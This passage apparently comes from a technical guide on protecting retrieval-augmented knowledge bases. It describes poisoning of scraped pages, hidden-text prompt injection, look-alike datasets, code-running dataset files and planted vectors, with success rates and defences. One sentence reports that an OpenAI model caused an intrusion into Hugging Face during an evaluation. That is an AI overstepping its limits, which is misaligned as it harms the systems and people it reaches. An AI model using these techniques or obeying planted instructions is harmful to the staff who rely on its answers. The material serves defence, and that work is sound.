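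Before connecting to any acquired system, even through a read-only connector, the buyer should take an inventory and assess the systems for compromise. The inventory should list each share, wiki, mailbox, index, connector and account, and who can write to it. The Australian guidance recommends looking beyond official inventories, because they often omit the worst-maintained systems. It also recommends exchanging security test results and incident registers instead of policy documents. If the buyer can't get reasonable assurance that no intruder is active, building new systems may be safer than moving the old ones.

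Moving old documents to new servers doesn't remove harmful content from them, though. The same guidance recommends scanning imported data with two antivirus products and comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, before and after transfer. Antivirus software looks for malicious code, not false text, and a matching checksum shows only that the copy matches the seller's file. For pages where a false line would be expensive, such as bank details, someone has to compare the text with an independent source.

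**A separate index for each origin** keeps the seller's material out of ordinary answers until someone approves it, and lets the buyer remove all of it at once if an intrusion is discovered later. The Marriott case is a good reason to plan for late discovery, since ten months of review did not find the intruders.

Searching both indexes and merging the results brings back some of the problem. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores similarity scores and gives each chunk points for its position in each list:

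score(x) = Σ 1 / (c + rank of x in the list)

Here c is a constant. Because each chunk appears in only one company's index, the sum has a single term, and the merged results alternate between the two lists. With k = 5, each index supplies at least two chunks, even if that index holds nothing relevant. It is better to choose the index by the user's employer, so that the seller's staff get answers from the seller's policies and everyone else gets them from the buyer's.

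**Re-embedding from the source text** puts all approved material into the same vector space and discards any tampered vectors, but it does not correct false statements in the text. Li and colleagues estimate that re-embedding 138 million documents through OpenAI's interface would cost about $166 with its smaller model and $1,079 with its larger one. They consider this too expensive to repeat often, but a buyer needs to do it only once. At those prices, a million chunks of 600 tokens (word pieces) would cost about $12 or $78. Finding the original documents will probably take far more effort, and a vector store that arrives without them should stay out of use.

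**A named owner should approve each collection.** Under the Australian guidance, organisations should decide who owns an inherited system before they authorise its use, and the same rule suits documents. The owner of the travel policies should be somebody in finance who knows which version applies. If nobody will vouch for a ticket archive from 2017, the organisation can leave it out of the assistant's index.

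**Precedence and expiry metadata** deal with the two hotel caps. Each policy chunk needs fields for the staff it covers, the date it takes effect, the date it expires and the document that replaces it. The retrieval software should filter on these fields before it passes anything to the model. The old entries expire on the day the group adopts a single cap.

A document's date alone is a poor guide to its authority. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) built a test set of versioned company policies, including daily expense limits, in which some topics also had a recent chat message with the wrong figure. A newest-first rule would favour the message, so each entry also needs a rank for the authority of its source.

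The buyer still has to find contradictions between the two companies' documents. OWASP advises reviewing combined datasets thoroughly, but 50,000 chunks from each company make 2.5 billion pairs to compare. Even checking five retrieved chunks against each other takes ten comparisons per question, and *ConflictRAG* (2026) runs a lightweight classifier first so that a language model doesn't have to read every pair. The buyer can reduce the work by comparing each policy clause only with its nearest neighbours from the other company.

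Language models are reasonably good at the comparison. In Liu and colleagues' tests on 2,293 examples, Gemini-3.5-Flash detected 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it flagged were real. Models seem better at finding a disagreement when that is their only task than at mentioning it in an answer.

**Removing old accounts** is the last step of the move. The FTC alleges that Marriott and Starwood often failed to close former employees' accounts promptly. For a knowledge base, connector accounts matter as much as former employees' accounts, because a connector that still uses the seller's credentials can add documents after the owner has approved the collection. The buyer should make these accounts read-only at the start, replace their passwords and keys once the copy is complete, and then delete any that no approved collection needs.

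## Pages scraped from the web

Unlike documents obtained through an acquisition, a web page that a company has indexed still belongs to someone else, who can change it at any time without telling anyone.

Suppose the finance department wants the travel assistant to answer questions that the company's own policy doesn't cover. The department adds a city's page on tourist tax, a hotel chain's cancellation terms, a travel forum, and an annual trade conference's website, which lists partner hotels with booking links. A scraper, a program that downloads web pages and keeps their text, visits all four sites every Sunday night.

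Scraping can go wrong at each stage. Whoever chooses the sources usually looks at a few pages and judges the site by its reputation, but the approval covers whatever those addresses return in future, and often every page beneath them. The web server can often recognise the scraper as a program and send it a different version of the page from the one a person would see. Text extraction may keep words that no reader can see, and it removes most of the layout that separates the owner's text from visitors' comments. When the scraper fetches the page again, it normally overwrites the old copy without showing anyone what has changed.

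### A page that changes after approval

In split-view poisoning, the content a program downloads from a web address differs from what people saw when they approved the address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in a study of training data. Datasets such as LAION-400M, which covers 408 million images, contain only web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. If a domain's owner stops paying to renew it, anyone can register it and serve new images from the old addresses.

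At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year by buying lapsed domains. Older datasets were more exposed. Lapsed domains hosted 0.7% of LAION-400M, from 2021, but 6.5% of PubFig, a 2010 set of face photographs. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no images from them, and in six months logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anybody had carried out the attack.

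The cost per thousand images matters less for a knowledge base, because an attacker may need to control only one page. Suppose the conference organisers let their domain lapse after the last event, and a fraudster buys it, restores the old site and changes the booking links. The page looks the same as before, and on Sunday night the scraper replaces the good links in the store with the fraudulent ones. A dataset downloaded before the sale would still have the original links, but a recrawled store takes in the change within a week.

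Recrawling also has advantages. Once someone corrects a page, the next crawl corrects the store, whereas a published dataset keeps the bad version permanently. The company can also keep a copy of the page it approved and compare every later version with that copy. According to the NSA guidance, web-crawled training datasets have no such original to check against.

A page can also change or disappear without any attacker. If the hotel chain moves its terms to a new address, the old address may return an error, and a scraper that treats errors as "no change" will leave the old terms in the store indefinitely. Some expired domains return other content instead of an error. Carlini and colleagues found one whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement, and a text scraper could similarly store a page of adverts as if it were hotel information.

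### An edit timed for the crawl

An attacker who controls a page for only a few minutes can still succeed if they know when a program will copy it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and studied it on Wikipedia, whose editors usually undo vandalism quickly. Training datasets use snapshots of Wikipedia, which it took on the 1st and 20th of each month by copying the articles in order of their ID numbers. From earlier snapshots, the researchers could predict when the program would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon undoes it on the live site.

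They compared these predictions with 18 months of edit history and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8%. They made no edits themselves. The estimate leaves out rate limits and bans, which would stop most bulk editing but would hardly affect someone who wanted to change a single article.

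A company's own crawl works differently because the store keeps replacing its copy. Let L be the time that a bad edit stays online and T the longer time between crawls. For an edit made at a random moment:

chance that a crawl captures it = L / T

average time in the store = (L / T) × T = L

Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. With a weekly crawl (every 168 hours), an edit made at a random time and live for 2.5 hours has a 1.5% chance of capture. A captured edit stays in the store for a week, so randomly timed bad edits spend an average of 2.5 hours there, the same as on the page. An attacker who knows the crawl time can edit just before it and expect the full week every time. Crawling daily would cut this to 24 hours, but starting the weekly crawl at an unpredictable time would help more, because the attacker's edit would have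 only a 1.5% chance of capture.

Timing an edit for a private crawler is harder than timing one for Wikipedia's data dumps, which follow a published schedule. Ordinary forum members can't see when the company's scraper visits, but the forum's administrators can find its requests in the server logs, and after a few weeks they would easily see that it comes on Sunday nights.

### Comments and reviews on approved pages

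Even a company that scrapes only its own website may store text written by strangers. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that add AI chatbots to websites and found 15 that could scrape the site's pages to supply the chatbot with information. In tests, all 15 also collected third-party text, such as customer reviews, without distinguishing it from the owner's product descriptions. Many could repeat the scrape automatically.

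Kaya and colleagues then looked at 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed reviews or comments on their product pages, and 13 of the chatbots could repeat details from them. This is probably an undercount, since some chatbots refused to discuss customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions. A hostile review could therefore have reached the chatbots of at least 13 of the 100 shops, although the researchers posted none to test this.

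Seven plugins also made the models more likely to follow instructions in such a review, because they put the scraped text in the part of the prompt meant for the operator's instructions, which models learn to prioritise. In experiments, planted text made models perform unauthorised tasks in 25–100% of cases when the prompt mixed it with the operator's instructions, and in 0–25% when the prompt kept the two separate. Most of the plugins did not show shop owners which stored text the chatbot had retrieved, so an owner who noticed a strange answer could not easily trace it to a review.

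Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how little text an attacker needs to add. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open-source research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. User-generated pages, mostly from Reddit, made up 17–23% of the pages retrieved, and the same few pages recurred within a topic. For each topic, the researchers added about 13 words recommending an invented business or product to the most frequently retrieved of these pages. They made the change inside the agents' software and posted nothing online.

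| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives the modified text | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report cites the modified page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report names the invented entity | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report names it, among runs that received the text | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The 38–51% in the last row is how often reports named the invented entity when the agent had received the text, although the paper's abstract calls it a citation rate. Across all runs, the rate was 22–37%.

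Only part of this applies to a stored index. The 57–76% in the first row depends on a search engine's ranking, which a private store doesn't use. The forum comment is in the company's store only if the scraper fetched the thread after the comment appeared, and it reaches the model only if its chunk ranks among the top k. The agents received a search snippet of about 25 words from each page, so 13 extra words made up about a third of the text. In a chunk of several hundred words, the same 13 words would have much less influence on the vector or the model.

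A second test more closely resembles retrieval from a stored index. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. OmniThink split the threads into pieces of about 1,000 characters and kept the three most similar to each section of its report. It named the invented entity in 30% of the runs that received a modified thread. Once it retrieved a stray recommendation, a RAG system built on a similar model would probably repeat it at a comparable rate. However, the agents used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old and fairly weak model, and the test used questions on which people often want other customers' opinions.

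A stored copy can also outlast the original. If a moderator deletes the comment on Monday, the company's assistant can keep using it until the following Sunday. However, the attacker can't monitor a private index as they can a search engine, so they have to guess which pages it contains or question the assistant about its sources.

### Instructions already on the web

Two 2026 studies searched public web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for nearly 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions, and the rest were harmless, such as tutorials and articles about the subject. The real instructions appeared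 on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across only 285 sites. Adding results from two search engines for internet servers brought the total to 15,387.

Site operators wrote 81% of these instructions in the Common Crawl data. People who post on platforms, such as job advertisers, wrote 18%, and commenters and other users wrote 2%. Across the whole collection, 8,894 instructions were meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them output random numbers, 4,093 to restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose bots. Another 1,521 were meant to promote a product, source or person, and 13 to extract secrets. (One instruction can have several aims.) Many operators are apparently defending their sites against scrapers in general, including the travel assistant's. An employee would easily notice a reply full of random numbers, but might well believe a planted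 hotel recommendation.

Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the affected pages and found that 93% of those archived three months earlier already had an instruction, as did 77% at six months and 66% at twelve. These figures are biased towards long-lasting text, because the archive's crawler was unlikely to capture an instruction that was online for only a week. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the instructions that had been in ordinary page elements. Still, waiting a few days before admitting a page would have kept out very few of the instructions.

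To test the effect on models, the researchers sampled 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, in four formats.

| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

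Models followed the instructions most often in plain text, the format that retrieval systems usually store. Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, and the other groups followed 2.4–3.4%. In HTML, the model can see that a sentence sits in a hidden element, but in plain text it looks like any other sentence. The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly misleading, because those formats were often too long for the model to process. In six runs, a model pointed out the instruction and obeyed it anyway.

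These tests put the whole page in the prompt. In a retrieval system, an instruction to print random numbers would reach the model mainly when it shared a chunk with text relevant to the query, as short instructions often would.

In a similar scan, *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google researchers also searched Common Crawl for known phrases. They used the company's Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and people reviewed the results. The scan found pranks, guidance on how to summarise a page, business promotion, and attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and others to delete the user's files. Most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners, and the researchers saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

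Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands, and three months is a short period for inferring a trend. The scan also misses most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login.

Both studies found only text that matched known phrases, so their counts are minimums. They also counted commands but not false facts, which is a more important limitation for a knowledge base. Neither study would have counted a page that gave the wrong tourist tax in an ordinary sentence, and nobody seems to have measured how common such pages are.

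### Text that readers can't see

Browsers follow style rules that set the colour, size and position of text. A simple extractor discards these rules with the rest of the page's code, so hidden text, like the white-on-white line in OWASP's résumé example, comes out as an ordinary sentence. About half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in headers, technical messages that a server sends with a page. Extractors normally ignore headers. Another 30% were in ordinary page elements, whose text extractors keep.

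By the researchers' criteria, 92% of the instructions in page elements they could still find and check were invisible. The usual methods were matching the text colour to the background, covering the text with another element, positioning it outside the visible area, and shrinking it. However, the criteria included any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the minimum for normal text in web accessibility guidelines, so some of the text counted as invisible was probably pale but readable.

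*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested what happens after a retrieval system indexes such text. The study built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, put instructions in five kinds of places, and measured how often a model followed an instruction after the system retrieved it for a question.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Cleaned HTML | Normalised characters | All defences |
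|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34% | 12% | 33% | 5% |
| Text positioned off-screen | 30% | 10% | 29% | 5% |
| Image descriptions | 28% | 11% | 27% | 5% |
| Accessibility labels | 10% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Text with invisible characters | 23% | 23% | 8% | 4% |

Cleaning the HTML removes hidden elements and risky attributes before extraction. Normalising replaces unusual characters with standard ones and deletes invisible ones. The setup in the last column also includes a rule that the model must cite a retrieved passage for every sentence.

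These rates are much higher than the 3.9% for plain text in the summarisation tests, probably because Guo and Wei wrote their own instructions and used mostly small, older models. The comparison between defences is more useful than the absolute rates, and it shows that the two cleaning steps stop different attacks. The steps had little effect on ranking or speed. Together they lowered a standard ranking score (the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant result) from 0.462 to 0.450, and cleaning the HTML made responses about 3% slower. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used visible instructions, which neither step removes.

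Scrapers also download the PDF and Word files linked from a page. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) reports that two common extractors output text hidden in Word files as ordinary content. Extractors can also miss visible text. They often skip footers, footnotes and text boxes, which can contain important limits or exceptions. In one example, a model summarised a manual without its pressure limit because the extractor read only the main body of the file.

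Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text can catch both problems. A program opens the page in a browser, records the text a reader would see, and lists every passage that appears in only one version. If the conference page has 620 words in the extract and 590 on the screen, a reviewer need only read the 30 extra words. The program should read the screen version from an image of the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes fonts that display one character where the file stores another, and a program that took the text directly from the browser would get the stored characters.

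Comparing the text a reader sees with the text the extractor gets produces false alarms, because web pages hide text for good reasons, such as collapsed menus and descriptions for blind users. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) measured how often ordinary Office files contain hidden content. Hidden spreadsheets and some other constructions were rare enough to justify a closer look, while image descriptions, hidden columns and a few others occurred in roughly 3–17% of files. The paper also found that removing invisible text misses most of the ways a file can show a reader one value and give the extractor another. The comparison also doesn't catch false statements in the visible text.

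### Controls at each crawl

The company's first control is a source allowlist, a list of addresses the scraper may visit. Each entry should name a section of a site, such as the hotel chain's terms but not its guest reviews, and a staff member who vouches for it. The scraper should not follow links or redirects off the list. Well-known sites are somewhat safer, since Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of instructions among the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp rise beyond the 100,000th. An agreement with the publisher, or a data feed from it, is better still because many of the instructions target uninvited scrapers.

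Before each crawl, the scraper should look up the domain's registration record. A domain that lapses and is bought by someone else normally gets a new creation date, so if that date is later than the company's approval, someone must check the site again. This would have caught the conference fraud. It wouldn't catch a hacked site or a domain that was transferred without lapsing, and it produces occasional false alarms. In one image dataset, Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have been resold, but whose owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily.

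The store should also keep a hash, or checksum, of each page, but a mismatch shouldn't lead to automatic rejection. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a 2018 image dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million had the original hash, and many of the others had presumably just been resized or recompressed. Web pages change even more often, with new dates and adverts at every visit, so it makes sense to hash the extracted main text instead of the whole file.

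If the hash differs, a program can compare the two versions and send a reviewer the changed passages, starting with changes to prices, links, phone numbers and bank details. Unimportant changes can go through automatically. The program should compare each new version with the last one a person approved. Otherwise an attacker could change the page in small steps that each look trivial beside the previous week's copy.

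A delay before admission protects against short-lived edits. The scraper fetches the page, fetches it again a day later, and admits only the passages present both times. Carlini and colleagues estimate that on English Wikipedia, allowing a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%. The NSA guidance gives snapshot publishers the same advice, and also recommends randomising the order in which they copy pages.

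The 90% figure covers only edits that somebody eventually undid, so it leaves out the ones nobody noticed. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of made-up articles on Russian history over more than a decade. A delay also doesn't help when the attacker owns the page, and it makes urgent news, such as a rail strike, a day late. For such news, the assistant could link to the live page.

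User-edited pages need their own index, with a trust label that the retrieval software can read. The assistant could then use the travel forum for opinions about hotels, identified as opinions, but never for questions about prices, payments or rules. Where a page mixes the owner's text with reviews, the scraper should separate them before it removes the layout, because afterwards there may be no reliable way to tell them apart. Kaya and colleagues built a prototype that isolates user-generated content in this way.

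For web-crawled data in general, the NSA guidance recommends trusting information only if it appears on many different sites. This makes attacks harder, but websites copy from one another, so ten pages that list the same tourist tax rate may all have taken it from one mistaken page. For a fact like this, the city's own page is better evidence than any number of travel blogs.

### The cost of leaving out user-edited pages

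The simplest policy is not to scrape pages that the public can edit. Zhang and colleagues tested it by blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, in one of their research agents. The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The reports' score, which a model assigned on a five-point scale, fell from 4.30 to 4.26, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

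Those losses look small, but the measures aren't very sensitive. The researchers note that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, and that the variety measure doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about first-hand accounts. A report could get the same grade even after losing the only warning that a hotel charges for late cancellation despite its stated terms. Blocking also stops only the listed platforms, so comments on an ordinary news site would get through.

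None of their other defences was shown to work better. Having a language model screen every retrieved page would have increased model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if it screened only user-generated pages, and they did not measure how well it would work. Statistical detectors (also covered under admission checks) did little better than chance. Comparing the finished reports with clean ones didn't help either, because poisoning changed the reports so little.

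How much useful information exclusion removes depends on what the assistant is for. The travel assistant would lose some useful opinions about hotels, but it could still answer nearly everything from the company's policy and official pages. A shop's chatbot would lose more, because customers ask whether a shoe runs small, and the reviews may be the only place with an answer. The finance department can check four websites by hand but not four thousand, and the NSA guidance advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it.

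## Downloaded research datasets and scientific papers

Unlike a scraped web page, a downloaded file can't change after someone approves it, so a company can check it once and keep using the same copy. The weakness of this route is that people often skip the check because they assume someone at the research platform or journal has already done it.

Suppose the finance department wants the travel assistant to cover destinations and travel health as well. One employee downloads a dataset of encyclopaedia articles about cities from Hugging Face, a popular public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and picks a version with ready-made vectors to save computing time. Another adds 300 medical papers on jet lag, vaccines and blood clots during long flights. The dataset may not be the one its name suggests, opening it may run code, and its vectors may not match its text. Even genuine papers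 may be found to be wrong two years later.

### Look-alike names and unknown parents

On Hugging Face, a dataset's address combines an account name with a dataset name, and anyone can open an account whose name resembles a well-known one. In 2025, researchers compared 219,812 datasets on the platform with the 100 most trending ones and found 625 with look-alike names. In a sample of these, 42% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, or about 260 datasets if the sample was typical. The researchers also found 302 look-alikes among 127,011 organisation accounts, about 5% of which showed explicit malicious intent.

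These are small numbers for a platform of that size, and a look-alike name doesn't prove that the contents are false, since people also upload harmless copies. But the comparison covered only imitations of the 100 most prominent datasets, so it left out specialised collections that a company might well want for a knowledge base, such as one on travel medicine.

Even the correct name can lead to the wrong files, because an attacker can register a publisher's abandoned account name, as MITRE's catalogue warns. Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, found this weakness in software that fetches AI models by name alone. Dataset addresses on Hugging Face have the same form as model addresses, so the employee's download script could later fetch an attacker's files from an address that is safe today.

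To prevent this, the employee should follow a link to the dataset from the publisher's own website or the paper that introduced it, and record the exact version. Hugging Face gives each saved state of a dataset its own identifier. A script that requests this identifier (pinning) should get either the same files every time or an error. A checksum adds protection only if the reference value comes from a separate source, because anyone who can replace the file can usually replace a checksum on the same page. Pinning also blocks the publisher's corrections, so someone has to check newer versions periodically and decide whether to switch.

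It is harder to find out what a dataset consists of. Many datasets are subsets, translations or mixtures of older ones and inherit their errors. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, tried to trace the datasets behind 3,859 AI applications on Hugging Face. Only 308 applications named their datasets directly. The researchers then had a language model look for dataset names in the descriptions of the applications and their models, and checked its findings by hand. They identified 2,406 datasets and found a parent dataset for 68 of them (2.8%).

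Many of the others are probably originals, so this doesn't mean that 97% of datasets hide their origins. But an original looks the same as a copy whose uploader didn't mention the source. Ma and colleagues note that software libraries come with files that list their dependencies, whereas information about a dataset's lineage comes largely from what users write about it. The researchers collected 1,229 risk reports on libraries from public vulnerability databases. For datasets, they had to search user discussions, where they found 18 reports.

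The applications in the study mostly used these datasets to train models, not to fill a knowledge base, but a company that downloads one for retrieval reads the same descriptions. If a parent dataset turns out to be contaminated, nobody will notify the company, and without a record of parents it can't tell whether it holds the affected entries. A dataset used to answer staff questions should have a named parent or a publisher who confirms that it is original, and the provenance record is the natural place to store this information.

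The employee should also find out what the dataset is for, since some research collections contain false statements by design. For example, the test policies in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* come with chat messages that give wrong expense limits. There seems to be no documented case of a company indexing such a collection by mistake, but it could easily happen if a pipeline keeps the text column and drops the column that marks which entries are false.

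### Files that run code

Some dataset formats hold only data, while others can include scripts or settings that the loading software executes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July that began when a malicious dataset ran code in the company's processing systems. The company found no evidence of tampering with public datasets. Days later, OpenAI said its models had caused the intrusion during an evaluation, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

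The program that loads documents into a RAG system usually holds credentials for the vector store. If loading a bad dataset runs code inside that program, the code might be able to change any entry in the store, including the hotel policy that finance wrote.

A company can remove most of this risk by accepting only formats that hold plain data, such as CSV or Parquet tables, and by switching off any option that lets a dataset supply its own loading script. When the only available version needs a script, or the file is a PDF or an Office document, the conversion should happen on a machine with no passwords and no connection to the internet or the company's network. The machine converts the file to plain text, and only that text goes into the store. The company then deletes the machine and uses a fresh one for the next job.

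Scanning the files first is worthwhile but not enough. Ma and colleagues mention malicious models on public hubs that got past security scans. Isolation works even if a scanner misses the code, because the code can't reach anything useful to steal or change. Neither measure will remove a false figure from the city dataset.

### Vectors that match almost every question

The city dataset also comes with a vector for each article. Li and colleagues found that vectors from two versions of an embedding model often aren't compatible, but they mainly studied deliberate tampering with vectors. In their Black-Hole Attack, the attacker adds vectors that lie close to those of a large share of possible questions and attaches any text to them. Unlike the attacks on answers described by Zou and colleagues, which start from a particular question, this attack doesn't require the attacker to know what anybody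 will ask.

It relies on the way vectors of texts on related subjects form clusters, because a vector at the centre of a cluster is moderately close to everything in it. For example, every travel text might have a vector made of two perpendicular parts. One part, of length 0.7, is common to all travel texts, and the other, of length 0.71, is specific to hotels, visas or mileage. The whole vector then has a length of about 1. Two texts on unrelated travel subjects share only the common part, so their similarity is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

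The specific parts average out at the centre of the cluster, leaving only the common part. A vector of length 1 in that direction has a similarity of 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 with every travel text and every travel question. When an employee asks about hotels, the central vector therefore scores higher than all the chunks on visas and mileage. A real hotel chunk scores higher than the central vector only if its specific part is close enough to the question's. With k = 5, the central vector enters the prompt unless at least five real chunks are that close.

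The same argument works for distances. If m is the average squared distance between a vector x and the centre of its cluster, and y is another vector drawn independently from the cluster, then:

average |x − centre|² = m

average |x − y|² = 2m

The distance between two vectors reflects how far both deviate from the centre, while a vector's distance to the centre reflects only its own deviation. With few dimensions, some vectors still land very close to each other by chance. With hundreds of dimensions, the chance differences largely cancel out, and a vector rarely has a neighbour closer than the centre. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the centre was almost never the nearest point with 10 dimensions, but in a single cluster with 1,000 dimensions it was nearest in up to 100% of cases. In real text collections divided into clusters of about 100 vectors, the centre was nearest for at least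 74% of the vectors.

The researchers also found that these central regions are almost empty, presumably because real paragraphs are about something in particular. A vector that an attacker places there has few others to compete with in retrieval.

They tested the attack with three embedding models and the same three public collections that Zou and colleagues used, adding vectors equal to 1% of the store.

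| Collection | Share of the top ten results that was planted | Questions with at least one planted result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

The last column shows what Li and colleagues call the attack success rate, which counts planted results that the system retrieved, not wrong answers. In a store of a million vectors, 1% means 10,000 planted entries, whereas Zou and colleagues planted five per question. With one embedding model, adding only 0.1% still filled 15–41% of the top ten places.

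To measure the effect on answers, the researchers attacked a complete question-answering system. Its F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder set of questions. These are large drops, but they don't show how often the system repeated the attacker's text, since an irrelevant passage may lower the score by crowding out useful ones. Hidden instructions are a greater worry here, because the model can follow them even when they have nothing to do with the question.

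### Four levels of access

What an attacker knows about the store matters less than one might expect. Li and colleagues compared four situations.

| What the attacker has | Share of the top ten results that was planted |
|---|---|
| A copy of every vector in the store | 77% on HotpotQA, 53% on Natural Questions, 55% on MS-MARCO |
| A copy of a tenth of the vectors | 62%, 26% and 19% |
| Only public collections of questions and the same embedding model | 93%, 81% and 39% |
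| A public dataset with ready-made vectors, which the victim later downloads | 71–76% on three published datasets |

The attack that used public questions did better on HotpotQA and Natural Questions than the one that used a full copy of the store. Questions tend to resemble one another in form, so their vectors lie in similar regions whatever the subject, and the attacker can aim at those regions. The public-question attack worked on 10 of 14 collections, where the researchers defined success as filling at least 30% of the top ten places. It failed on the other four, where questions and documents had very similar vectors.

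In three of these situations, the attacker still needs a way to write vectors into the company's store. An attacker who tampers with a public dataset doesn't, because an employee downloads the dataset and adds it to the store. The attacker only has to persuade someone to choose the altered version, and a look-alike name can help. If a clean original exists, comparing the number of entries would expose the addition, since even 0.1% of a million entries is a thousand extra rows. This check isn't possible when the original publisher is the attacker, because there is no clean version to compare against.

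### Which defences failed

Changing the type of search index made little difference because the attack depends on the positions of the vectors, not on how the database finds them. Enlarging the store did not reliably protect it either. After the researchers enlarged it by half with unrelated documents, the planted share fell by only 1% on MS-MARCO and was still 33% on HotpotQA. With reranking, planted entries still appeared in the results for more than 80% of questions.

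They then tried three published methods for adjusting vectors so that central points lose their advantage, and a filter that removes vectors retrieved unusually often in sample searches.

| Defence | Planted share of the top ten | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None, attacker has a full copy | 53–77% | – |
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centring the vectors and giving them equal length | 2–12% | 59–77% |
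| noHub, which rearranges all the vectors | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| Frequency filter, attacker has a full copy | 2–7% | 95–96% |
| Frequency filter, attacker uses public questions | 17–92% | 95–96% |

Z-score normalisation left the attacker with a larger share than using no defence. Centring blocked most planted vectors but also lost between a quarter and two-fifths of the relevant documents, which few companies would accept.

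The frequency filter is the most useful of these, since it took only seconds with an approximate index and reduced accuracy only slightly. But it draws its sample searches from the stored documents, and vectors aimed at the regions where questions lie rarely turn up in those searches, so the filter misses them. Another group's filter, which looks for entries too close to cluster centres, had the same gap. It caught 98% of the planted vectors when the attacker had a full copy and 13.5% when the attacker used public questions. Searching with real employee questions instead might close some of the gap, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

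Reading the text doesn't help either, since the attacker can attach a harmless-looking paragraph to any vector.

Re-embedding does work, because it discards the supplied vectors. A download, like an acquired index, needs it only once, and the cost is so low that using the ready-made vectors saves very little money. The attached text still enters the store, but its new vector reflects its content, so it can be retrieved only for questions on its own subject.

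### Genuine papers that turn out to be wrong

The 300 medical papers involve no attacker. Journals sometimes retract, or withdraw, a published paper because of errors, unreliable data or misconduct. The journal marks its own online version, but a PDF downloaded before the retraction doesn't change.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, followed 1,330 retracted randomised trials. They found 847 systematic reviews, papers that collect all the evidence on a question, that had included data from these trials in their calculations. They then repeated 3,902 of the pooled analyses without the retracted trials. The apparent effect switched between benefit and harm in 8.4% of them, statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%.

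The odds that the direction would change were about 2.6 times as high in analyses with 10 trials as in those with 20 or more. The retracted trials had substantially distorted the conclusions of 68 of the 847 reviews, and 157 clinical guideline documents used evidence from those 68 reviews.

Deleting a retracted trial from a knowledge base may therefore leave its result in place. If the travel assistant's store also holds a review that pooled the trial and a guideline that cites the review, the same mistaken advice can reach an employee from two reputable documents that haven't been retracted. Most of the reviews don't need deleting, though, because the large majority of analyses kept both their direction and their significance. A reviewer should check how much a review's result depended on the retracted trial.

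A single check at intake isn't enough, because retractions often come late. Half of the retractions in the study came more than 21.3 months after publication, and a quarter came after more than 89.8 months, about seven and a half years. The true delays are probably longer, because the count excludes trials that journals have yet to retract. If the travel papers followed this pattern, a check on a one-year-old paper would catch about a quarter of eventual retractions, and a check at two years would catch slightly more than half.

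### What models remember about retractions

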